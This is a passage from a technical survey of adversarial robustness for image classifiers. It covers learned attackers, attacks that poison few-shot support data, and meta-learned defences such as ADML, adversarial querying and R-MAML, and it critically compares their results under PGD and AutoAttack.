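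Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, since a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by a tester who knows how it works. A simple example is dividing the logits by a constant. To allow for such attacks, RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists two figures for each entry. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that these are the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack.

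Recent work keeps both requirements. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attackers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The checklist calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and evidence that the attacks have converged. The paper's experiments run AutoAttack at several perturbation limits on 1,024 images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to how the tester configures the attack.

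For a meta-learned defence, the tester should therefore run AutoAttack on models trained for unseen tasks and add an adaptive attack aimed at whatever φ controls. The outer loop has had thousands of updates to exploit weaknesses in the attack used during meta-training, so testing with that same attack gives especially weak evidence of robustness. This matters for two methods covered in later sections: evolved loss functions, which were tested only with FGSM, and training sets optimised so that a model trained on them without adversarial examples is robust.

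### Learned attackers in adversarial training

If a fixed attack is easy to exploit, one response is to let the attack improve during training. Jiang and colleagues replaced PGD with a convolutional network *g* that generates the perturbation. Here the attacker is meta-learned and the defender is trained as usual, by gradient descent on attacked images. The parameters φ belong to the attacker, and training adjusts them to raise the defender's loss:

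$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(\theta,\; x_i + g_\phi\big(x_i, \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\big),\; y_i\Big)$$

The network's last layer limits its output to between −ε and ε, so every perturbation is within the allowed range. The attacker uses the same weights for every image, whereas PGD starts again on each one. The attacker can therefore learn what effective perturbations have in common, and it needs only one or two gradients per image. It is needed only during training.

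Jiang and colleagues compared three attackers. The simplest received only the image, another also received the gradient of the loss, and the third applied the gradient version twice. They also tried a "slim" attacker that shrinks the image inside the network to save time. All their defenders were wide residual networks with 34 layers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, maximises the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct one.

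| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | – | 1,311 |
| Learned, image only | 94.5% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Learned, with gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 618 |
| Learned, two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 805 |
| Learned, slim, with gradient | 85.3% | 53.0% | 42.7% | 480 |

The image-only row shows that a defender trained against a weak attack can keep nearly all of its clean accuracy and still have no robustness to PGD. The attacker in that row gets no information about how the defender's loss responds to each pixel, and Jiang and colleagues found that its training was unstable.

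Testing with only one attack can be misleading. Against PGD, the defender trained with the slim attacker does 1.9 points better than the one trained with the full-sized gradient attacker, but against CW it does 10.8 points worse.

The two-step attacker's gain of 7.3 points over PGD training is harder to interpret, because Jiang and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 baseline from Mądry and colleagues' published results. On CIFAR-100, they trained the baseline themselves. Robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 31.0% under 20-step PGD and from 26.0% to 32.3% under CW, while clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

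The PGD-based defenders passed the checks for gradient masking. In one check, 100,000 random perturbations of each CIFAR-10 test image left the two-step defender's accuracy at 83.1%. But Jiang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which appeared in March 2020, the same month they revised their paper.

Their highest figures come from a different base method, adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs an image so that its internal features resemble those of another image and also adjusts the label. Adding a learned attacker raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 80.9% under 20-step PGD, and from 61.7% to 73.5% under 100-step CW. Croce and Hein tested another network trained by interpolation, without the learned attacker. Its robust accuracy fell from the published 68.7% to 36.5% under AutoAttack, below that of ordinary PGD training. The gradient-free Square Attack also did more damage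 to it than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is one of the warning signs. The 80.9% is therefore poor evidence of robustness until someone tests that model with stronger attacks.

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept the iterative form of PGD and learned only its update rule. They began by checking that a better inner attack helps at all. On MNIST, they let a line search choose each PGD step size during training, and robust accuracy against ordinary PGD rose from 87.3% to 88.7%. Against PGD with the same line search, it rose from 86.1% to 88.0%. Line search is too slow for regular use, so they trained a small recurrent network to choose the steps instead:

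$$(\delta_t, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi(g_t, h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \delta_t)$$

The network *m* receives the gradient *g*_*t* for one pixel value and a memory *h*_*t* of earlier steps, and returns the change δ_*t*. It needs only 120 parameters because the same network handles every pixel value, with a separate memory for each. Xiong and Hsieh removed its constant terms because they would keep changing the image even after the gradient reached zero at the best perturbation. The attacker's score is the defender's loss summed over ten steps, with step *t* weighted by *t*, so early progress counts but the final image counts most. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the defender.

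The table shows the lowest robust accuracy under any of the attacks that they tried, which included 100-step PGD and CW.

| Data and network | PGD training | With learned optimizer | TRADES | TRADES with learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 94.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.8% | 42.9% | 45.9% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 45.1% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% |

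The gains range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and training takes about twice as long. For TRADES with the wide residual network, clean accuracy also fell by 1.7 points, so part of that gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The method passed a transfer test in which the VGG-16 defender was at least 63% accurate on images that fooled a surrogate, well above its 42.9% under direct attack. Xiong and Hsieh did not use AutoAttack either, but their gains are easier to believe than a jump of ten points or more because they are smaller and are measured against baselines that they trained themselves.

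A network trained against an earlier learned attacker, by Jang and colleagues, was tested with AutoAttack. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 37.4% to 35.0%, so most of the robustness was real, but it was well below that of Mądry and colleagues' network. On MNIST the drop was larger, from 94.6% to 88.0%. Training against a learned attacker isn't automatically better than training against PGD, even when it avoids severe masking.

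### Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack

A learned attack can also test defences instead of training them. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network to choose PGD's update directions, aiming for an attack that would work on defences it had not encountered. In effect, each defence is a task and the attack is the learning algorithm.

The network's score *J* is the defended model's loss summed over the attack steps, minus a penalty for straying from the direction PGD would take. The penalty stabilises training. Where projection holds a pixel at the limit, small changes in the network's output have no effect, so the gradient through that step is zero. When computing gradients, Yang and colleagues treated the projection as if it did nothing.

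To help the attack generalise, they split the training defences at random into *F*₁ and *F*₂ for each update and maximised

$$J(\phi; F_1) + \mu\, J\big(\phi + \beta \nabla_\phi J(\phi; F_1);\; F_2\big)$$

where β is a step size and μ a weight. As in MAML, the last term takes one step on some tasks and scores the result on others. With four training defences, three went into *F*₁ and one into *F*₂. The benefit was tiny: on new defences, robust accuracy was only around 0.05 points lower than with an attack trained on all four together.

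The main experiment covered 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, eight of which were not used to train the attack. The learned attack reduced robust accuracy by 0.03 to 0.40 points more than AutoAttack on all 12, using about 2,000 model evaluations per image compared with AutoAttack's 7,400. Much of this strength came from the attack's use of an existing method for choosing varied starting points. The learned updates lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points compared with that method alone. Without retraining, the attack also slightly outperformed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-100 models and one of two ImageNet models, and tied with it on the other.

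These small margins suggest that the existing figures for adversarially trained models are reliable, since an optimiser searching for a better update rule found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. But Yang and colleagues tested no other kind of defence, so their results are weak evidence about models in which masking is likely.

### Attacks outside the training set

A model that resists every attack within one threat model may still fail under another. Zhang and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy across attacks was below that of random guessing. Other researchers have tried varying the perturbations during training. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), for example, uses a generative network to do this because the robustness gained from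 training with a single attack depends on that attack.

Meta-learning suggests another approach, which is to prepare a model to adapt quickly to new attacks. Peng, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark for this in *MAD* (2023). They ran 30 attacks against an undefended ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and kept only the images that fooled it. After removing attacks that produced too few examples, they had 22 attacks for MNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10.

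Meta-AT applies MAML's inner and outer loops to attacks instead of classes. In each task, the support data contain clean images and examples of five attacks, and the query data contain clean images and further examples of one of those attacks. When a new attack appears, the defender fine-tunes the classifier on one attacked image per class.

Peng and colleagues report a defence success rate, which measures what share of the accuracy lost to an attack the defence restores. They compared Meta-AT with adversarial training and two faster variants of it, YOPO and ATTA.

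| Method | MNIST, learned attacks | MNIST, new attacks | CIFAR-10, learned attacks | CIFAR-10, new attacks | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-AT | 101.4% | 79.6% | 90.7% | 73.0% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial training | 98.4% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 62.7% | 82.8% |
| YOPO | 84.9% | 72.8% | 52.7% | 47.4% | 55.3% |
| ATTA | 36.8% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

A rate above 100% is possible because the defended model can classify attacked images more accurately than the original model classified clean ones. But the original model's accuracy on MNIST was 98.84% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, so even a perfect defence should score only 101.2% under the stated formula. The 101.4% must have been calculated differently.

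The comparison also favours Meta-AT because it fine-tunes on examples of each new attack before the test, while the other methods get none. The faster variants are also weak baselines here. ATTA's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing, and YOPO's is 55.3%, although Yang and colleagues list a YOPO model with 87.2%.

Peng and colleagues prefer a score that multiplies the success rate by e^(−*t*), where *t* is the running time in hours. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training took 2.7 hours, so its 79.8% success rate becomes a score of about 5%. Meta-AT's time is just over a minute, so it scores about 89%, but that time appears to exclude the meta-training done before fine-tuning.

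The most serious limitation is that nobody attacked the defended models directly. The benchmark's images fooled an undefended network, so every defence is tested only against a transfer attack with fixed images. A white-box attacker would compute new perturbations against the fine-tuned model, and the benchmark does not measure how well Meta-AT would withstand those. The results do suggest that a model can quickly learn to recognise a new family of altered images from a few labelled examples. This would help a defender who has already collected examples of an attack, as long as the attacker does not adapt to the updated model.

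### Attacks on the support data

In few-shot learning, an attacker may also be able to change the images that the model learns from. The meta-loss in the previous section allows perturbations of the query data *Q* but assumes that the support data *S* are clean. An attack on the support data solves a different problem:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} L\big(A(\phi, S + \delta),\, x,\, y\big)$$

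The attacker now perturbs the training data that the learning algorithm *A* receives and leaves the query images unaltered. This is a form of data poisoning, but it happens after meta-training has finished. One successful attack can damage every later prediction on the task.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this on 5-way 5-shot tasks in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. Their attacker doesn't see the query images, so it maximises the adapted model's loss on the clean support images. It finds the perturbations by differentiating through the inner loop, and it picks the images to perturb one at a time, choosing whichever does the most damage. The table gives MAML's accuracy on clean Mini-ImageNet query images, with perturbations limited to 8/255, for tasks on which it had done well before the attack.

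| Support images changed, out of 25 | One inner step | Ten inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random noise of the same size on ten images lowered accuracy by only about one point. With ten attacked images, the model did worse than one that learned the task from random starting weights, so the attack removed the benefit of meta-learning. More inner steps reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

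The attacker can also choose which class the model fails to recognise. By changing all five support images of one class, Xu and colleagues reduced accuracy on that class to around 10%. They could also reduce accuracy on a class by changing only the images of another. This indirect attack hardly affected ProtoNet, because changing the images of other classes doesn't alter the target's class average.

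These attacks assume full access to the model. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) examined attacks without it. Their main target was Simple CNAPs, a few-shot learner that uses a separate network to adapt its feature extractor to each task. With full access, jointly optimised perturbations of 20% of the support images were highly effective, even on query images the attacker had not used. These perturbations did far more damage than a simpler "swap" attack, which creates ordinary adversarial query images and inserts them into the support data.

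The joint attack lost its advantage when the attacker prepared the images on a surrogate model with a slightly different feature extractor. With half the support data poisoned, it did no better than the swap. Oldewage and colleagues tried several remedies, including varying the clean images during the attack and randomly switching off parts of the surrogate, but none gave the joint attack a significant advantage. The threat is therefore greatest when the attacker has the exact model. An attacker without it can still use the swap, which takes less computation.

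One proposed defence inspects the support data before learning from them. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) considers an attacker who replaces all the support images of one class. The replacements look normal and the classifier groups them together, but it no longer recognises genuine images of that class. The detector filters the images and checks the set's self-similarity. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) assumes the same attacker, with full access to the model.

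The outer loop could instead include the support attack in the meta-loss, but this would take much more computation, because each step of an attack on the support data has to repeat the inner training and differentiate through it. In the earlier MAML example, a clean update took 21 computations, and a 7-step attack on the query data added only 7. A 7-step attack on the support data would add about 147, so the update would take eight times as much computation as a clean one.

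## Learning robust starting weights for few-shot tasks

The three main methods for learning robust starting weights differ in which of a task's data they attack in the outer loop. ADML attacks both the support and query data, adversarial querying attacks only the query data, and R-MAML gives each attack its own weight in the objective so that researchers can compare the options. The original experiments favoured meta-learning over ordinary adversarial training, but later studies with better baselines and stronger attacks mostly did not.

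### ADML

ADML, short for adversarial meta-learner, is the earliest of the three. Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, built it by extending MAML. It adapts the starting weights φ to each task twice, once on the clean support data *S* and once on attacked copies *S*′:

$$\theta_{\text{clean}} = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi, S), \qquad \theta_{\text{adv}} = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi, S')$$

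The outer loop then swaps the data. It scores the weights that adapted to attacked images on the clean query data *Q*, and the weights that adapted to clean images on attacked query data *Q*′:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i L(\theta_{\text{adv},i},\, Q_i), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i L(\theta_{\text{clean},i},\, Q'_i)$$

FGSM generates both sets of attacked images. Yin and colleagues intended the swap to move φ to a point from which training on either clean or attacked images leads to weights that handle both. Their baseline, MAML-AD, mixes clean and attacked images in both loops.

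On 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with clean support data, an FGSM attack with a perturbation limit of 2 (apparently on the 0–255 scale) cut ordinary MAML's accuracy from 61.5% to 36.7%. MAML-AD's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.7%, but ADML's fell only from 59.4% to 57.0%. When the support data was attacked too, ADML still classified 55.3% of the attacked query images correctly.

Their own results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, suggest this test was too weak. ADML's 5-shot accuracy was 65.7% under FGSM with a limit of 2 but 59.2% with a limit of 0.2. An attacker with the larger limit can use any perturbation the smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher at the larger limit. ADML was trained at the limit of 2 and had probably overfitted to the perturbations FGSM produces at that size, the same failure Mądry and colleagues saw in ordinary adversarial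 training. FGSM also did surprisingly little damage to undefended models. It left ordinary MAML with 28.6% accuracy on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, whereas 10-step PGD with a limit of 2/255 left only 3.2% in later experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Goldblum and colleagues re-implemented ADML and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet was 18.5%. A classifier that gives every image the same answer scores 20% on any 5-way task, with or without an attack.

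### Adversarial querying

Adversarial querying minimises the meta-loss described earlier. After training on each task's clean support data, it attacks the query images with PGD and updates φ to lower the loss on the attacked images. The procedure does not depend on how the inner loop works, so Goldblum and colleagues could apply it to MAML, ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet. For the last three, φ is the weights of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers and stays fixed on new tasks while only the last stage, or head, changes.

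To test whether meta-learning was necessary, they also tried robust transfer learning. They trained the same feature extractors by conventional adversarial training with 7-step PGD on all the training classes at once, then attached the same heads. The table gives their main comparison on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
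|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, ordinary meta-learning | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| R2-D2, robust transfer learning | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

The table's comparison with ADML mixes two learners, since ADML is a form of MAML and the adversarial querying result uses R2-D2. When MAML was trained with adversarial querying, its robust accuracy was 23.1%, 4.6 points higher than ADML's, but its clean accuracy was 33.5%, 14.3 points lower. Much of the advantage in the table therefore comes from R2-D2.

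The comparison with transfer learning does hold the learner fixed. Each cell below gives clean and then robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet.

| Learner | Transfer, 5-shot | Querying, 5-shot | Transfer, 1-shot | Querying, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32.8 / 18.0 | 33.5 / 23.1 | 25.8 / 15.5 | 21.4 / 17.9 |
| ProtoNet | 31.1 / 22.3 | 52.0 / 28.0 | 25.6 / 18.1 | 33.3 / 17.7 |
| R2-D2 | 39.1 / 25.3 | 57.9 / 31.5 | 27.9 / 17.7 | 37.9 / 20.6 |
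| MetaOptNet | 50.2 / 22.5 | 60.7 / 28.1 | 34.7 / 16.0 | 43.7 / 18.4 |

With five examples per class, querying beats transfer learning by 5 to 6 points of robust accuracy for every learner, and usually by much more on clean images. With one example, the gaps shrink, and ProtoNet is slightly more robust after transfer learning (18.1% against 17.7%). That exception means little because both figures are below the 20% that a constant answer would score. One image per class is too little for any of these methods at this attack limit, since only R2-D2 with querying scores above 20% robust accuracy, and only slightly.

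Adversarial querying passed Goldblum and colleagues' checks for gradient masking. Restarting PGD from 20 random points lowered R2-D2's robust accuracy only from 31.5% to 30.3%. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 59.7% under a transfer attack, compared with 44.8% under direct attack. Goldblum and colleagues also tried pre-processing defences and denoising blocks, but neither did better than adversarial querying alone.

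### Why attacking the query data is enough

The query data represent future test images, so attacking them prepares φ for attacks at test time. Attacking only the support data would produce a learner that trains on attacked images and does well on clean ones, when the goal is to do well on attacked test images.

Attacking both is reasonable, but it doubles the number of attacks during meta-training. It may also require adversarial training on each new task, so that training on the task matches the inner loop used in meta-training. Goldblum and colleagues tested this option with MAML. The last column shows robust accuracy when the model also trains on attacked support data at test time.

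| Task | Attack in meta-training | Clean | Robust | Robust, attacked support at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Query only | 33.5% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Query and support | 30.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Query only | 21.4% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Query and support | 22.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query only | 97.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
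| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query and support | 95.6% | 77.7% | 95.7% |

On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, attacking the support data as well makes the model slightly worse on both measures. The 1-shot difference is about one point in the opposite direction, but neither model is much better than guessing there, even on clean images. The difference is clearest on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. There, the model meta-trained with attacked support data loses 18 points of robust accuracy if it then learns a new task from clean images. Goldblum and colleagues describe this loss as a general drawback, although on Mini-ImageNet it is half a point or less.

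A model trained by adversarial querying has no particular preparation for the poisoned support data in the previous section.

### The last layer and the choice of loss

If φ provides the robustness, training on a new task can reduce it. Goldblum and colleagues cite earlier work on transfer learning finding that robustness resides largely in a network's early layers and that retraining those layers reduces it. They therefore ran a version of MAML that updates only the last layer, both in meta-training and at test time. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 33.5% to 40.1% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%.

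The method for fitting that last layer also affects robustness. With the same R2-D2 feature extractor, robust accuracy was 31.5% for ridge regression, 28.4% for class averages and 24.7% for a support vector machine. Without attacks in meta-training, ridge regression and the support vector machine had almost identical clean accuracies, 73.0% and 73.2%. The support vector machine looks for the widest margin between classes, but that margin is in the space of features, so it is only weak evidence of robustness to changes in pixels.

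Goldblum and colleagues also replaced the outer loop's loss with TRADES and called this variant meta-TRADES. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for R2-D2 on 5-shot tasks at three weights for the TRADES penalty.

| Outer loss | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 57.9 / 31.5 | 69.3 / 44.8 |
| Meta-TRADES, weight 1 | 56.0 / 31.0 | 66.3 / 45.6 |
| Meta-TRADES, weight 3 | 51.5 / 32.3 | 61.4 / 46.5 |
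| Meta-TRADES, weight 6 | 34.3 / 22.0 | 58.3 / 45.9 |

At its best setting, meta-TRADES gains 0.8 points of robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet but loses 6.4 points on clean images. On CIFAR-FS it gains 1.7 and loses 7.8, which is also a poor trade-off for most purposes. The collapse on Mini-ImageNet at a weight of 6 may not be real. The 5-shot figures for that setting, 34.3% and 22.0%, are identical to the 1-shot figures, so a 1-shot result may have ended up in the 5-shot table.

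### R-MAML

Wang and colleagues put these choices into one formula. Let *R* be a robustness term, such as the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation. R-MAML, their robust version of MAML, solves

$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta_i, Q_i) + \gamma_{\text{out}}\,R(\theta_i, Q_i)\Big], \qquad \theta_i = \arg\min_\theta \Big[L(\theta, S_i) + \gamma_{\text{in}}\,R(\theta, S_i)\Big]$$

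The inner problem starts from φ, and a few gradient steps approximate its solution. The weight γ_in controls how much the model trains on attacked support data, and γ_out controls how much attacked query data counts in the meta-loss. Ordinary MAML sets both to zero. Adversarial querying sets γ_in to zero and makes γ_out so large that the clean query loss has a negligible effect.

When γ_in is zero, R-MAML follows the same steps as adversarial querying, except that it updates φ to reduce a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked query examples.

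Wang and colleagues compared this version with one that also attacks the support data, on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network. They trained both versions against 10-step PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the limit that Goldblum and colleagues used. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy under PGD at every limit from 0 to 10/255. Adversarial training on each new task also added little, raising robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. Like the results for adversarial querying, these show that an attack in the outer loop is enough.

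For a visual explanation, they looked for the change to an image that would most strongly activate a given neuron. In both robust versions, these changes traced the outlines and colours of objects, but in ordinary MAML they had no recognisable form. The pictures suggest that the two robust versions learn similar features, but they don't measure robustness.

The table compares the variants at 2/255 in the same 1-shot setting.

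| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| R-MAML | 40.9% | 22.9% |
| R-MAML, FGSM in training | 40.8% | 23.0% |
| R-MAML, adapting the last layer only | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| R-MAML, TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 37.1% | 25.5% |
| R-MAML, contrastive | 38.6% | 26.8% |

Adversarial querying has 2 points more robust accuracy than R-MAML but 11 points less clean accuracy. The two methods balance the same two goals differently. γ_out sets that balance, and Wang and colleagues chose 0.2 after trying several values. They call adversarial querying's trade-off much poorer, and their choice is sensible for anyone who expects mostly clean inputs.

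Adapting only the last layer improved both clean and robust accuracy for adversarial querying, but with R-MAML it lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and left robust accuracy about the same. The two experiments differ in the number of examples, the perturbation limit and the loss, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the different results.

The contrastive variant is the only one that clearly beats adversarial querying on both clean and robust accuracy. It adds a third term to the meta-loss, which rewards the network for giving similar features to two versions of the same image and different features to different images. The versions can be crops, rotations or attacked copies. This term needs no labels, which helps when each task has few of them. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, the contrastive variant had 58.0% clean and 35.3% robust accuracy, against 52.3% and 34.0% for adversarial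 querying.

But those figures all come from MAML. Goldblum and colleagues' R2-D2 with plain adversarial querying scored 69.3% and 44.8% on the same benchmark, with the same limit and twice as many PGD attack steps. So changing the learner and its network made more difference than any of R-MAML's refinements.

### Robust features without meta-learning

Later work showed that robust transfer learning could do much better than the poor early results used to argue for meta-learning. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, ran standard adversarial training once on all the training classes, with 7-step PGD at 8/255. They then froze the feature extractor and, for each new task, fitted only a new head on clean support images.

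Their simplest head, a linear classifier, had 38.4% clean and 28.8% robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' 1-shot setting with a four-layer network and the smaller limit. Wang and colleagues' own baseline of conventional adversarial training had only 28.2% and 19.0%. The linear head also beat the contrastive variant's 26.8% robust accuracy, so R-MAML's advantage over conventional training came largely from a weak baseline.

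The better head, the calibrated nearest centroid, assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre. One photograph is a poor estimate of a class's centre, so the method borrows from familiar classes. If *z* is the feature vector of a support image and μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two training classes closest to it, the new centre is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(z + \mu_1 + \mu_2)$$

With five images per class, it averages five such centres. The table compares both heads with adversarial querying on 5-shot tasks. All models use a ResNet-18 network, and each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the latter measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255. CUB contains bird photographs, and TieredImageNet is similar to Mini-ImageNet but larger.

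| Data | Adversarial querying | Adversarial training, linear head | Adversarial training, calibrated head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 59.3 / 32.2 | 61.4 / 30.6 | 61.3 / 33.4 |
| CIFAR-FS | 65.0 / 34.2 | 62.2 / 31.6 | 64.4 / 39.1 |
| CUB | 68.4 / 37.1 | 69.8 / 37.1 | 71.5 / 44.3 |
| TieredImageNet | 66.7 / 43.7 | 68.5 / 40.3 | 68.5 / 44.6 |

With a linear head, ordinary adversarial training matches querying on CUB and trails it by 1.6 to 3.4 points of robust accuracy on the other three datasets. With the calibrated head, it is ahead on all four. Part of the gain comes from weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the feature extractor's weights during training and uses it at test time. Without weight averaging, the calibrated head's robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet is 30.4%, below querying's 32.2%. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of meta-learning, because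 ordinary adversarial training also has a better head and a better training recipe. The reproduction of querying also looks weak on CIFAR-FS, where its 34.2% is more than ten points below what Goldblum and colleagues reported for R2-D2.

The head can also reduce the robustness provided by a frozen feature extractor. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried generating extra feature vectors for each new class and training a classifier on them. On Mini-ImageNet, this method's robust accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 33.4% for the calibrated head on the same features. They think the classifier becomes biased towards the generated features, which are all clean. Training the linear head on attacked support images also lowered 1-shot robust accuracy slightly, from 19.6% to about 19%.

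The simple method scales better to deeper networks. With DenseNet-161, a much deeper network, querying's robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet fell to 16.7%, while the calibrated head reached 33.9%. Training times were similar on a wide residual network, at about 100 hours for querying and 90 for the simple method. The simple method's epochs were faster, but it ran for 250 of them instead of 60.

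Another benefit is that any method for training robust classifiers can supply the features. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used interval bound propagation, which bounds the values each layer can produce under any allowed perturbation and so can guarantee that a prediction won't change. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with perturbations of up to 8/255, they proved that 23.3% of test images would keep their correct label, while 28.1% withstood PGD. The proven figure is only slightly above the score from always giving the same answer.

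Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) also started from ordinary adversarial training in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12 network, plain adversarial training reached 60.7% clean accuracy and 47.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 64.5% and 30.8% for adversarial querying and 62.8% and 45.8% for R-MAML. They then added a classifier that learns to tell attacked features from clean ones, extra weight for the images that an attack damages most, and a small network that cleans up features after extraction. Together these raised accuracy to 64.6% clean and 50.7% robust.

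These results make meta-learning look much worse than Subramanya and Pirsiavash's do, but the two studies also report different baselines. Plain adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 47.4% in one and 30.6% in the other, on the same benchmark and under nominally the same attack. The studies used different networks and heads, but that may not explain a 17-point difference. The gap between plain adversarial training and querying in the 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues is about as large as this difference between baselines, so it should be treated with caution.

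### Tests with AutoAttack

Testing with a stronger attack helps show which of these figures are reliable. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on the earlier methods and on one of their own, RESISTANCE. The table shows 5-shot results with ResNet-12 at 8/255. "Episodic" means training proceeds task by task, as in meta-learning. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) is another episodic method, which tries to align the features of clean and attacked images.

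| Method | Training | Mini-ImageNet: clean / PGD / AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS: clean / PGD / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | Episodic | 64.5 / 30.8 / 25.7 | 65.8 / 44.0 / 41.6 |
| R-MAML | Episodic | 62.8 / 45.8 / 36.1 | 65.6 / 34.8 / 27.8 |
| *Defensive Few-shot Learning* | Episodic | 65.0 / 50.8 / 46.5 | 65.8 / 53.9 / 50.6 |
| Dong and colleagues (2022) | Ordinary | 64.6 / 50.7 / 47.6 | 67.0 / 52.7 / 50.9 |
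| RESISTANCE | Both | 68.8 / 53.8 / 50.5 | 74.8 / 61.6 / 58.8 |

R-MAML lost the most accuracy, 9.7 points on Mini-ImageNet, when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack. In the 2022 tests by Dong and colleagues, one-step FGSM had already done slightly more damage to this network than 20-step PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. With a four-layer network on CIFAR-FS, R-MAML fell from 32.7% under PGD to 19.3% under AutoAttack. Adversarial querying lost 5.1 points on Mini-ImageNet and 2.4 on CIFAR-FS, so most of its robustness was real. A few other results are odd. For example, on another benchmark R-MAML was more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD.

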